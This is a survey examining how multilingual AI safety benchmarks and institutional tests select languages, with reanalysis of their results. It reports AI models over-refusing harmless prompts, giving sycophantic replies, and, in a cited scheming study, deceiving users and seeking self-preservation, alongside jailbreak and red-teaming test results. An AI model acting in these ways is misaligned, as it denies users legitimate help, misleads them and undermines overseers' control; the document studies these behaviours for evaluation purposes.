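In the table below, a dash marks the sets that later papers describe without giving the reason for their languages.

| Benchmark | Year | Languages | Basis of choice | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 2023 | 9 and English | Three from each web-share tier, by judgement | Human translation |
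| Yong and colleagues | 2023 | 12 and English | Four from each Joshi tier, spread over regions and families | Machine translation |
| XSafety | 2023 | 10 | – | Translation |
| Aya Red-teaming | 2024 | 8 | – | Written by people in each language |
| RTP-LX | 2024 | 28 | – | Human translation and adaptation |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 2025 | 17 | Coverage of the PolyGuard guardrail | Translation |
| LinguaSafe | 2025 | 12 | – | Mixed |
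| IndicSafe | 2026 | 12 | "Major" languages of one region | Human translation |
| Lingua-SafetyBench | 2026 | 10 | Range of families and scripts, by judgement | Translation with human checks |
| BabelSafe | 2026 | 12 | Available AI policy documents | Generated by models in each language |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | 2026 | 10 | Countries, by three aims | Generated by models in each language, selected by native speakers |

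Language counts aren't fully comparable across benchmarks because some designers count English and others treat it as the source for the translations. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, for example, wrote their prompts in English and used the English versions as a reference, but didn't include English in their 12 languages.

Native speakers did not write all the prompts labeled "native" in the last column. People wrote the Aya prompts, but language models wrote most of the material in BabelSafe and XL-SafetyBench. Native speakers then checked samples of the BabelSafe material and chose the final items for XL-SafetyBench. Generating prompts with a model avoids translation, but it limits the choice of languages to those the model can write well, which are probably not the ones in which models are least reliable.

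Six of the benchmarks have a published language list and some explanation for it: MultiJail, the GPT-4 test by Yong and colleagues, IndicSafe, Lingua-SafetyBench, BabelSafe and XL-SafetyBench. Together they cover 38 languages, including English. Twenty-five appear in only one list, while English and Arabic each appear in five. Half of the 38 are Indo-European, a family with only about 6% of the world's languages. The only language from the Americas is Guarani, and the only two from sub-Saharan Africa are Swahili and Zulu. These three appear only in the 2023 tests, not in any of the four from 2026.

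### Probability, variety or convenience?

None of these six is a probability sample. No team drew its languages by chance, and none followed a procedure for keeping them independent.

Several teams wanted something closer to a variety sample. Counting language families is only a crude check on variety, but it shows how much the lists differ.

| Benchmark | Languages, including English if tested | Families | Indo-European languages |
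|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Yong and colleagues | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| BabelSafe | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Lingua-SafetyBench | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| IndicSafe | 12 | 2 | 8 |

MultiJail is the closest to a variety sample. It was designed to cover several resource tiers, and its languages also happen to come from several families. But Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each have tens of millions of speakers, so it leaves out small languages. The test by Yong and colleagues covers fewer families for its size, but its low tier extends to languages for which most teams would have trouble finding staff.

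Shi and colleagues also aimed for variety, but their list looks more like a convenience sample. Seven of the ten languages are European, and the other three are Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. This skew may not be obvious from their results, because they divide the languages into "high-resource" (English and Chinese) and "non-high-resource" (the other eight). The second group includes German, French and Japanese, which Deng and colleagues put in their high tier.

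BabelSafe is harder to classify. It tests whether guardrails can apply local AI rules, so it needs places that have such rules. That makes its choice of sampling frame closer to Miestamo's phenomenon-based sampling than to convenience sampling, although it also depends on the documents at hand. Phenomenon-based sampling doesn't describe its choice among the EU's languages, which BabelSafe doesn't explain. XL-SafetyBench's third aim also fits phenomenon-based sampling, because a study of local models needs countries that have them.

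IndicSafe is more like an incomplete census of a small group of languages than a sample of a large one. The term "major Indic languages" has no definition, so readers can't check how complete it is.

The other benchmarks' language lists and methods only roughly indicate how the languages were chosen. XSafety's ten languages are among the most widely spoken, but they have little variety because seven are Indo-European. The benchmark is therefore more useful for estimating an average over users than an average over languages. Aya Red-teaming and RTP-LX could include only languages for which their designers found writers or translators, and PolyGuardPrompts uses the languages that a tool supports. All three are probably closest to convenience samples.

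RTP-LX does have the advantage of covering 28 languages. If a model failed badly in 10% of languages, a random sample of 28 would include none of those languages only about 5% of the time, compared with 35% for a sample of ten. The real chance of missing them is probably higher, because models are likely to fail worst in languages with few available translators.

### Cost, native speakers and comparability

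Designers have good reason to keep their lists short, because each new language requires more human translation. Extending MultiJail from nine languages to all 30 in the pilot would have raised the number of human translations from 2,835 to 9,450. Deng and colleagues point out that native speakers of each language are in limited supply, which makes machine translation more feasible.

Even with machine translation, labelling the answers can limit how many languages a study tests. Yong and colleagues paid Google 2 cents per 1,000 characters. If a request averages 100 characters, translating all 520 requests costs about a dollar per language, or about $80 for the 77 low-resource languages that Google's tool covered. But people labelled GPT-4's answers, so testing all 77 languages would have meant reading about 40,000 answers, compared with about 2,100 for the four languages the team chose.

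Human review is just as demanding when models write the prompts. For each country in XL-SafetyBench, two native speakers reviewed 200 candidate requests, 120 candidate scenarios and some shorter lists. Each reviewer needed a degree, relevant expertise and at least 15 years of living in the country. For BabelSafe, Zhao and colleagues recruited native speakers through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. Ten people checked each of 80 items per language, so the team could include only languages with enough suitable people on the site.

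Teams with fewer people can check fewer translations. Eighteen native speakers and reviewers worked on IndicSafe's 12 languages, an average of 1.5 per language, and they double-checked 720 of the 6,000 translated prompts. To add a thirteenth language, the team would have had to find another translator or check even less of the existing material.

Some languages are also more useful to include because earlier benchmarks cover them. To check whether extra safety training made ChatGPT less useful, Deng and colleagues tested it on ordinary questions from XNLI and X-CSQA, two reasoning datasets. Each dataset covered only six of MultiJail's ten languages, including English. Neither included Korean, Bengali or Javanese, so the team couldn't check two of MultiJail's three low-resource languages. Choosing only languages from earlier datasets would have avoided this problem, but it would have left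 out some of the languages researchers knew least about.

Benchmarks also differ in whether their prompts are comparable across languages. MultiJail and IndicSafe use the same requests in every language, so a difference between two languages can't come from asking about different subjects. BabelSafe gives this up to reflect local rules, so its Portuguese prompts come from 19 risk categories and its Turkish ones from six. XL-SafetyBench combines the two approaches, with 25 types of harm shared by all countries and 25 specific to each.

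These constraints explain why a list is short and why some languages could not be on it, but they don't explain the choice among the rest. A team that can find translators for 30 languages but afford only nine could list all 30 and select the nine by a stated rule, at almost no extra cost. Even without a rule, publishing the longer list lets readers see which languages the team passed over. Deng and colleagues named all 30 of their pilot languages, so readers can calculate how unusual the final nine are.

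## How do laboratories and public bodies pick languages for their own safety tests?

Governments and AI companies don't necessarily test in more languages than most academic teams, though they have more staff and money. When they explain their choice of languages, they mostly cite who took part or who could check the answers.

### The joint test by AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Several belong to an international network, which ran its first joint test in November 2024 and called it a proof of concept (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists the benchmarks used in the joint test as standard tests of maths, reading and general knowledge, so it measured ability rather than safety.

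The International Network of AI Safety Institutes turned to safety in its second joint test, the ten-language exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The network presented the first write-up, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, in Paris in February 2025.

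In the full report, Vij and colleagues explain that the languages were chosen to cover a range of resource levels and to match the institutes' own fluency, but much of the list reflects which countries belong to the network. Seven of the ten are official or main languages in a participating country, such as Swahili in Kenya and Malay in Singapore. Kenya was the only African participant, and Swahili is the only African language on the list.

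Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu are not official languages of any participating country. The Canadian institute handled Cantonese and Farsi, although Canada's official languages are English and French. Cantonese is one of the ten languages people in Canada most often speak at home. The test included Telugu but not Tamil, an official language of Singapore. The European Union also took part, but the test included only two of its 24 official languages, English and French.

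Membership therefore determined the candidate languages, and the group narrowed them to ten based on staff availability and the wish for a range of resource levels. Vij and colleagues don't list the other languages the institutes could have covered, so readers can't tell whether Spanish, Arabic and Hindi are missing because nobody was available to check them or because the group preferred other languages.

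The list is still more varied than most of the academic ones. Its ten languages come from seven families, one fewer than in MultiJail, and only three are Indo-European. The network gets some variety without a sampling rule because its members are in Africa, Asia, Europe and North America, but it could lose it if a few members left.

### What the institutes found

The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking prompts, which are meant to make a model ignore its instructions. The rest covered privacy (148), intellectual property (100), violent crime (100) and non-violent crime (100). Human reviewers judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

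On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues don't say which was which. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but scores in all of them were within about 10 to 15% of the English score. The gap depended on the type of harm. On jailbreaking prompts, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, with English scores about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other.

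A language's result on one model may not carry over to another. In Swahili, for example, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points, depending on the type of harm.

The institutes compared the human judgements with those of an automatic judge. The two disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), and in no more than 5% of cases in Swahili. Japanese and Mandarin have far more digital text than Swahili, so a team that used human reviewers only for low-resource languages would have missed some of the judge's worst results.

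The Canadian team translated only 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, and neither set covered jailbreaking. This is hard to reconcile with the reported total of over 6,000 new translations, because seven complete sets plus these two partial ones would come to about 5,300.

The Farsi set left out the type of prompt on which models did worst, which makes Farsi look safer than it may be. The Canadian team found 21 cases in which the Farsi answer was unacceptable and the English one acceptable, and six in which both were equally unacceptable. Together, these make up about 5% of the 496 Farsi answers, compared with average failure rates of 15% and 26% in the exercise. Vij and colleagues warn that the headline figures may exclude languages with partial sets, and readers should not rank those languages against the others.

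Another problem with Cantonese was that the models seldom replied in it. One model answered entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. The test could show whether the models recognised a harmful request in Cantonese, but it gave little evidence about how safe their replies in Cantonese would be.

The choice of institute also affected how reviewers judged the answers. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada, so helping would have been legal there. An institute in another country might have counted the same answer as a failure.

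### Singapore's regional challenge

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also runs its own red teaming tests, in which people try to provoke unwanted answers from models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes the first round, in late 2024. Participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural bias in four models, writing in English and in their regional language. The University of Tokyo (2024), which sent some of the Japanese team, lists China, South Korea, Vietnam, Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia among the other countries.

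IMDA chose a region and worked with a partner institute for each country, so the choice of countries determined the languages. IMDA's event page, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, explains that models need to address local cultures and languages as well as Western contexts. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* describes how the organisers and participants also agreed on the three main bias concerns for each country. Local participants were therefore needed to decide what to test as well as to read the answers.

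This approach makes the tests relevant to each country but harder to compare. The best-known result is also hard to compare across languages. According to Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*, most of the biased answers that participants found were not in English. But this share doesn't show how often prompts in each language produced a biased answer. If participants wrote 70% of their prompts in regional languages, the models were no more biased in those languages than in English. If they wrote half of their prompts in regional languages, the rate of biased answers was about 2.3 times as high in those languages as in English.

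The 2026 round tested whether applications leak private data, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official says that safety testing focuses on English, while people also use AI in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Khmer and dozens of Indian languages. Singapore led the institutes' joint test, but that test covered only one Indian language and did not include Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian or Khmer.

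### AILuminate adds languages through partners

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, grades chatbots with a safety test called AILuminate. It released the first full version in English in December 2024. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported that French, Chinese and Hindi versions would follow in 2025.

MLCommons added French to AILuminate first, and announced it at an international AI summit in Paris (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). Its partner was the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body for AI testing. For Hindi, MLCommons (2025) announced a partnership with NASSCOM, India's technology trade association. It had also selected the Indian organisation Tattle to write Hindi prompts, through what its *Robust Assessment Standard* describes as an open call for interest.

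In mid-2026, MLCommons still listed only English and French as available, with Chinese and Hindi in development. Both available languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, a narrow base for what MLCommons has called a step towards a global standard.

All four languages have many speakers, but this doesn't explain their order. Spanish has several times as many native speakers as French, which has about 80 million. The availability of partners explains more, at least for Hindi. An open call can bring in languages the organisers would not have thought of, but only if somebody who speaks them hears about the call and has time to apply.

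AILuminate's prompts have been used in more languages than its grades cover. The institutes took 400 of their 699 prompts from it and translated all or some of them into nine languages. MLCommons is now exploring Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, among other languages, for a version that combines text with images. *AILuminate Multimodal* explains that the prompts for this version are developed for each culture instead of simply translated from English. This should make them more realistic, but each new language then needs writers as well as translators or reviewers.

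### A laboratory that reports one average

AI companies publish much of their own safety testing in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test of single harmful requests on 16 policy topics. Anthropic ran it in English, Mandarin Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, French, Russian and Korean, and doesn't explain alongside the results why it chose these seven languages.

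The seven languages use six scripts, but four are Indo-European, and none was in the low-resource tier in MultiJail's pilot study. The result therefore can't show whether the model is as safe in languages such as Swahili or Burmese.

The number of speakers doesn't explain this list either, because it includes Korean, with about 80 million speakers, but not Spanish, with around 500 million. Anthropic may have considered how many customers it has in each language, how much misuse it sees, or which languages its reviewers can read. These would all be sensible criteria, but they would produce different lists.

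Anthropic combines the results for the seven languages into a single figure. Without extra instructions from Anthropic or another company, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful requests. In Anthropic's chatbot, where the model receives additional safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%.

An average failure rate can hide a bad result in one language, but the lower the average, the less bad that result can be. Without the extra instructions, the model failed on 5.33% of all requests. If each of the seven languages had the same number of requests and every failure was in one language, the failure rate in that language would be seven times as high, or about 37%. For the chatbot, the same calculation gives at most 3.3%. Readers can therefore be fairly confident about the chatbot in all seven languages, but not about the model on its own, which is what other companies build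 on.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Without the extra instructions, Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points lower than the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traces most of the drop to requests about illegal substances, but the drop could be spread evenly across the seven languages or could come from a fall of almost 12 points in just one. Anthropic must have the results by language to calculate the average, so publishing them would need no further testing.

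*Section 8*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that this earlier model showed minimal differences across seven languages. A developer can't assume that the differences will stay small after each round of training.

Anthropic also tests longer conversations, in which a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm, but it doesn't say which languages it used. These conversations seem to be much harder for the model. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.30% of single requests without the extra instructions, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the longer conversations. The seven-language result covers single requests, the type of test on which the model already does well.

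### Members, markets, staff or a sampling rule

The table compares the published lists. For AILuminate it counts only the languages available by mid-2026.

| Test | Languages | Families | Indo-European languages | Separate results by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' joint test | 10 | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7 | 4 | 4 | No |
| AILuminate | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

None of these organisations describes a sampling design. The institutes came closest by aiming for a range of resource levels, but they don't say how many languages they wanted at each level.

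Choosing languages through members or partners means that each language comes with people who can check the translations and answers. But governments and organisations join for reasons unrelated to how safe models are in their languages. Countries without an AI safety institute probably also have less money for AI research and less digital text, so the test could miss some of the languages in which models are least safe.

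Choosing by market size would suit a company that wants to know how its model treats most of its users. Vij and colleagues similarly suggest that developers test in the languages of the countries where they offer a model, especially the languages it officially supports. The first part of this advice is stronger than the second, because developers that tested only supported languages could shorten their safety tests by claiming to support fewer languages. One of the two models in the joint test officially supports only English, although it can respond in other languages.

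## How much do the results depend on which languages were picked?

When a paper publishes its results for each language, anyone can leave a language out, recalculate the averages and see whether the conclusion changes. Deng and colleagues give these results for MultiJail. The table shows how often the two models, both now long out of date, gave an unsafe answer when testers asked plainly for harmful help.

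| Tier | Language | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Chinese | 2.22% | 3.49% |
| High | Italian | 2.86% | 2.54% |
| High | Vietnamese | 7.94% | 4.76% |
| | *High average* | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Medium | Arabic | 6.03% | 3.49% |
| Medium | Korean | 9.84% | 3.81% |
| Medium | Thai | 18.10% | 5.08% |
| | *Medium average* | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Low | Bengali | 28.25% | 12.70% |
| Low | Swahili | 7.94% | 6.35% |
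| Low | Javanese | 8.57% | 11.43% |
| | *Low average* | 14.92% | 10.16% |

### One language can reverse the order of the tiers

Deng and colleagues concluded that the unsafe rate rises as the amount of text in a language falls, and the tier averages fit this. However, Bengali accounts for 63% of ChatGPT's unsafe answers in the low tier. Bengali belongs in the medium tier by newer web counts, and moving it there makes the low tier look safer than the medium one. Leaving Bengali out has the same effect, because the unsafe rates for Swahili and Javanese average only 8.26%.

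For GPT-4 the order holds either way, and all three low-resource languages have higher rates than any of the other six.

The paper's best-known claim is that harmful answers are about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Without Bengali, the ratio falls from 3.4 to 1.9 for ChatGPT, but only from 2.8 to 2.5 for GPT-4.

Nothing suggests that the Bengali result is a mistake. When the team ran ChatGPT three more times with a different sampling setting, its unsafe rate averaged 31.85% in Bengali, 8.15% in Swahili and 9.42% in Javanese. But three languages are too few to show whether Bengali or Swahili is more typical of the low tier. Thai has a similar effect on the medium tier. Without Thai and Bengali, ChatGPT's average unsafe rates are almost the same, at 7.94% for the medium tier and 8.26% for the low tier.

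Suppose the team had tested only one language per tier. It could have picked three of its nine languages this way in 27 combinations. ChatGPT's unsafe rate would have risen from the high-resource to the medium-resource to the low-resource language in only 12 of them. GPT-4's would have done so in 18, and its rate would have been highest in the low-resource language in all 27.

Depending on which three of the nine languages were tested, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate could have been as low as 3.7% (Chinese, Italian and Arabic) or as high as 18.7% (Korean, Thai and Bengali). When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine translations, the average over all nine languages rose from 10.19% to 11.15%. Leaving out Bengali lowers the 10.19% average to 7.94%, a change more than twice as large.

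The tier gap is wider in the 2023 test of GPT-4 by Yong and colleagues, who used different requests and mostly different languages. GPT-4 complied with an average of 35.2% of requests in the four low-resource languages, 8.3% in the four middle ones and 3.4% in the four high-resource ones. The lowest rate in the low tier, 15.96% in Guarani, was higher than the 13.27% in Bengali, which this team put in the middle tier. Removing any one language would therefore not change the order of the tiers.

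The size of the gap would still have depended on which languages were picked. Zulu's rate was 53.08%, over three times Guarani's, and a tester could have picked either one alone to represent low-resource languages.

Deng and colleagues also found that the differences between language tiers shrank when the requests came with an adversarial instruction, so a grouping that matters for one test may not matter for another.

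### When the model doesn't understand the request

A model can have a low unsafe rate because it refuses harmful requests or because it doesn't understand them. In the test by Yong and colleagues, about two-thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, meaning they neither helped with the request nor refused it. The last column below leaves out the unclear answers, as Shen and colleagues do when they calculate harmful rates.

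| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Complied, as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 75.6% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 48.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86.2% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 46.6% |

Hmong goes from third-worst to worst. GPT-4 hardly ever refused requests in Hmong, and the language's rate over all answers was moderate only because most of those answers were useless.

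The rate over all answers describes the harm the model can do now, since a nonsensical answer gives no harmful help. The rate over clear answers better indicates what might happen if the developer improved the model's Hmong without adding safety training. But it is based on only about 174 of the 520 answers, and the requests that GPT-4 understood may differ from the rest.

Some results may reflect flaws in the test itself. In its unclear answers, GPT-4 sometimes repeated phrases, misread the request or translated it into English. Yong and colleagues did not investigate how many of these answers came from poor machine translation of the requests and how many from GPT-4's weak command of the language.

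Unclear answers can also hide a gap between tiers. Deng and colleagues tested Vicuna, an open model with no specific safety training, and found unsafe rates of 40% in the high-resource tier, 43% in the medium tier and 29% in the low tier. But 62% of its answers in the low tier were invalid. Among valid answers, the unsafe rates are 44%, 57% and 75%.

Leaving out invalid answers doesn't always restore the expected order. Llama 2 gave unsafe answers 2.2% of the time in the high tier and 1.7% in the low tier, where a third of its answers were invalid. Among valid answers, the rates are 2.4% and 2.5%, so there is still no real gap. ChatGPT's results without Bengali also remain reversed, with an unsafe rate among valid answers of 8.8% in the low tier and 11.5% in the medium tier.

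A model can also get a low unsafe rate by refusing almost everything. In IndicSafe, where a quarter of the prompts are harmless, Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. A tester who sent only harmful requests would have counted the model's refusals as good behaviour.

### Is the gap still there in newer studies?

The recent study with the most languages is the sycophancy test by Shah and colleagues, which measured in 38 languages whether models assigned a higher probability to an agreeing reply than to a disagreeing one. The team sorted the languages into 19 high-resource languages, 14 low-resource languages and five "zero-shot" languages that are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions. The table shows how often each model assigned the higher probability to the agreeing reply.

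| Model | High | Low | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Four of the models were clearly more sycophantic in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Gemma 3 showed almost no difference between the two groups, and Sarvam-M was slightly less sycophantic in low-resource languages, but both were much more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages. The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was about as large on dangerous subjects, such as illegal activities, as on neutral ones.

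Sarvam-M's result depends heavily on which languages represent the low-resource tier. Its developer built it for Indian languages, and of the study's 14 low-resource languages, 11 are South Asian and none is African. A low-resource tier made up of Swahili, Hausa and Zulu might have given a very different result.

MultiJail contains a similar case. SeaLLM-v2, which some of MultiJail's designers helped to build, has extra training in Southeast Asian languages. Its unsafe rate averaged 4.4% across Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese, which come from three different tiers, but was 30.5% in Swahili and 26.0% in Bengali. For a model like this, the developer's choice of training languages predicts the results better than the tier does.

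Failing to understand the text lowers a model's unsafe rate in MultiJail, but it could make a model look more sycophantic. A model that understood neither reply would choose more or less at random, and might prefer the agreeing one about half the time. Four of the six zero-shot averages are between 45% and 57%, so some of the increase could come from poor comprehension. That can't explain the rates above 70% that several models had on dangerous subjects in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

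Translation could also explain part of the gap. The team used the translation system NLLB for 11 of the 14 low-resource languages but for none of the high-resource ones. Two fluent speakers per language reviewed the translations and mostly agreed, which makes severe errors unlikely. Smaller differences in wording could still affect which reply a model prefers.

A study of scheming, which means secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow instructions, shows how much results can depend on which languages researchers call "low-resource". *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open Alibaba model, in six languages. One AI model held simulated conversations with Qwen, and another scored the transcripts from 1 to 10 for five behaviours, including deceiving the user and trying to preserve itself.

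The team found that average scores were 34.2% higher in the four languages it calls low-resource than in the other two, English and Chinese.

| Language | All five behaviours | Without self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.06 | 2.32 |
| English | 2.08 | 2.35 |
| Spanish | 2.63 | 2.44 |
| Arabic | 2.64 | 3.05 |
| Portuguese | 2.65 | 2.66 |
| Vietnamese | 3.16 | 2.86 |

MultiJail's pilot study classed Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese as high-resource and Arabic as medium-resource. Under that grouping, the scheming study has no low-resource languages, and Arabic scores only 5% higher than the average of the five high-resource languages (2.64 against 2.52). Truong and colleagues have a reason for their grouping, since English and Chinese appear to make up most of Qwen's training data. Their result may therefore be evidence about Qwen, but not about languages such as Swahili or Burmese.

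One behaviour, self-preservation, also accounts for much of the gap. The model got the minimum score of 1 on it in English, Chinese and Arabic, but 3.4 in Spanish and 4.4 in Vietnamese. Averaging only the other four behaviours reduces the gap from 34% to 18% and makes Arabic the worst language instead of Vietnamese.

Truong and colleagues report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.039), but their test shuffled 30 scores, five for each language, as though they were independent. There are 15 ways to pick two of the six languages, so English and Chinese would be the two lowest-scoring by chance one time in 15, or 6.7%. If each language counts once, the result therefore cannot meet the usual 5% threshold.

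Yoo and colleagues' study of the assistant persona covers more languages but doesn't directly measure safety. In Qwen3-32B, the persona's similarity to its English version ranged from 0.38 in Swahili to 0.91 in Spanish and generally rose with a language's share of the web. Gemma 2 27B showed the same pattern (rank correlation 0.83).

Being unlike English doesn't necessarily make a language unsafe. Chinese was the least similar to English of the high-resource languages in Qwen3-32B. Yet when the team tested the nine MultiJail languages with an adversarial instruction, Chinese was the only one in which the model never gave an answer in the most harmful category. In MultiJail, Swahili had the lowest unsafe rate of the three low-resource languages for both ChatGPT and GPT-4, though Yoo and colleagues studied different models.

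### Do failures in one language predict failures in another?

Two languages can have the same unsafe rate even if the model fails on different requests in each. Deng and colleagues found that 22.86% of their requests got an unsafe answer from GPT-4 in at least one of the three low-resource languages, compared with 12.70% in Bengali, the worst of the three. A tester who used only Bengali would have missed 44% of the requests that failed in at least one of these languages. On average, those requests failed in only 1.3 of the three languages.

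IndicSafe tests this more directly by giving ten models the same 500 prompts in 12 languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had GPT-4o label each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. They report 12.8% agreement, which is the share of cases in which the answers in all 12 languages got the same label.

This figure probably understates how consistent the models are. It requires all 12 languages to agree, which would happen only about 12% of the time if each language independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label. The labels also overlap. An appropriate refusal can count as either "safe" or "a refusal", so a model could refuse in every language and still appear inconsistent.

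The judge's mistakes lower the figure further. In a check of 400 answers, GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe answers as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If it made errors at that rate independently in each language, all 12 labels for a prompt would be correct only about 22% of the time. A perfectly consistent model would then seem inconsistent on most prompts. The errors probably cluster on difficult prompts, which would reduce this effect.

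By a less strict and more informative measure, 63.3% of the prompts that got a harmful label in English also got one in most of their Indian-language versions. For the other 36.7%, the English result was a poor guide to the other languages.

The gap between tiers is less clear in IndicSafe. Hindi and Marathi had more safe answers, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute this to differences in resources, but MultiJail's pilot study put Marathi in the low tier and Hindi in the medium tier. The share of unsafe answers across all languages also varied widely by model, from 1% for Grok-3 to 49.5% for Qwen1.5-7B.

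### Do family and script explain the rest?

If languages in the same tier can give such different results, testers might do better by also balancing language families or scripts. Shah and colleagues' analysis explained more of the differences in sycophancy once it included family and script, but adding any extra variables would have produced part of that increase.

The study's sample is too small to conclude much from this. Its 38 languages use 18 scripts, and 13 of those scripts are used by only one language each. For those 13 languages, the analysis can match the score exactly, whether or not the script has any effect. The usual correction is adjusted R², which lowers the share of variation explained as an analysis gains categories. Applying it to the published figures, with every family and script in the study's language list as a separate category, makes the fuller analysis worse than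 tier alone for five of the six models. For Sarvam-M the two are about equal, at 0.71 and 0.70.

Shah and colleagues also report that models were more sycophantic in languages with isolated scripts, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, and less so in those written in the Latin alphabet or Devanagari. The Devanagari result is more informative than those for the isolated scripts because three languages in the study use that script.

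IndicSafe's results are consistent with an effect of script. Hindi and Marathi, which had relatively good results, both use Devanagari, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi each have their own script. Language family doesn't separate the two groups, since Hindi, Marathi, Odia and Punjabi are all Indo-Aryan. With only five languages, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, and Hindi also has much more digital text than the others.

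A script could affect safety through the tokenizer. Shah and colleagues found that their general-purpose models tended to be more sycophantic in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces. This is a correlation, although they call it causal evidence, and it could reflect the amount of text available, since languages with little text usually get split into more pieces. Yoo and colleagues analysed web share and the number of pieces together. Each helped to predict how similar a language's assistant persona was to the English one, so neither fully accounted for the other.

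Yoo and colleagues also checked whether similarity to English in basic vocabulary, which partly reflects language family, could explain their results. Languages with vocabulary closer to English had an assistant persona closer to the English one. But when the analysis included web share, vocabulary had no clear effect of its own (p = 0.18), while web share remained a strong predictor.

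## Which languages, varieties and harms are left out?

Most safety datasets leave out every language except English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets published by December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were only in English and ten only in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one dataset each, and the other 16 combined English with at least one other language. One dataset used machine translation to cover 106 languages, while the other 143 together covered 31.

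Published research also concentrates on English. *XL-SafetyBench* cites a 2025 review by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, which found that over 90% of the literature ignores other languages. Lemofouet and colleagues searched specifically for work on languages other than English, and their search terms included Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic. Starting from about 1,500 records, they found few safety benchmarks for African languages, and translation was the main way of making datasets.

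These surveys may overstate the share of English. Röttger and colleagues asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, and Lemofouet and colleagues included only studies written in English. Both surveys could have missed a dataset described only in Chinese or Portuguese. But the English-only share would fall below half only if Röttger's team had missed more than 80 such datasets.

### Twelve families out of 215

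The multilingual benchmarks are the exceptions, but they also leave out most of the world's language families. The table below is an original count made for this report from the language lists of six of these benchmarks. For RTP-LX, it uses the 28 languages of the first version.

| Benchmark | Languages, including English if tested | Families | Languages from sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
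| MultiJail | 10 | 8 | Swahili |
| XSafety | 10 | 4 | None |
| RTP-LX | 28 | 10 | Swahili |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 | 6 | None |
| Aya Red-teaming | 8 | 3 | None |
| IndicSafe | 12 | 2 | None |

Together, the six cover about 40 languages from 12 families, while the classification that Miestamo and colleagues use has 215 families. More than half of the 40 languages are Indo-European. Swahili is the only one from Niger-Congo, a family of more than 1,000 languages.

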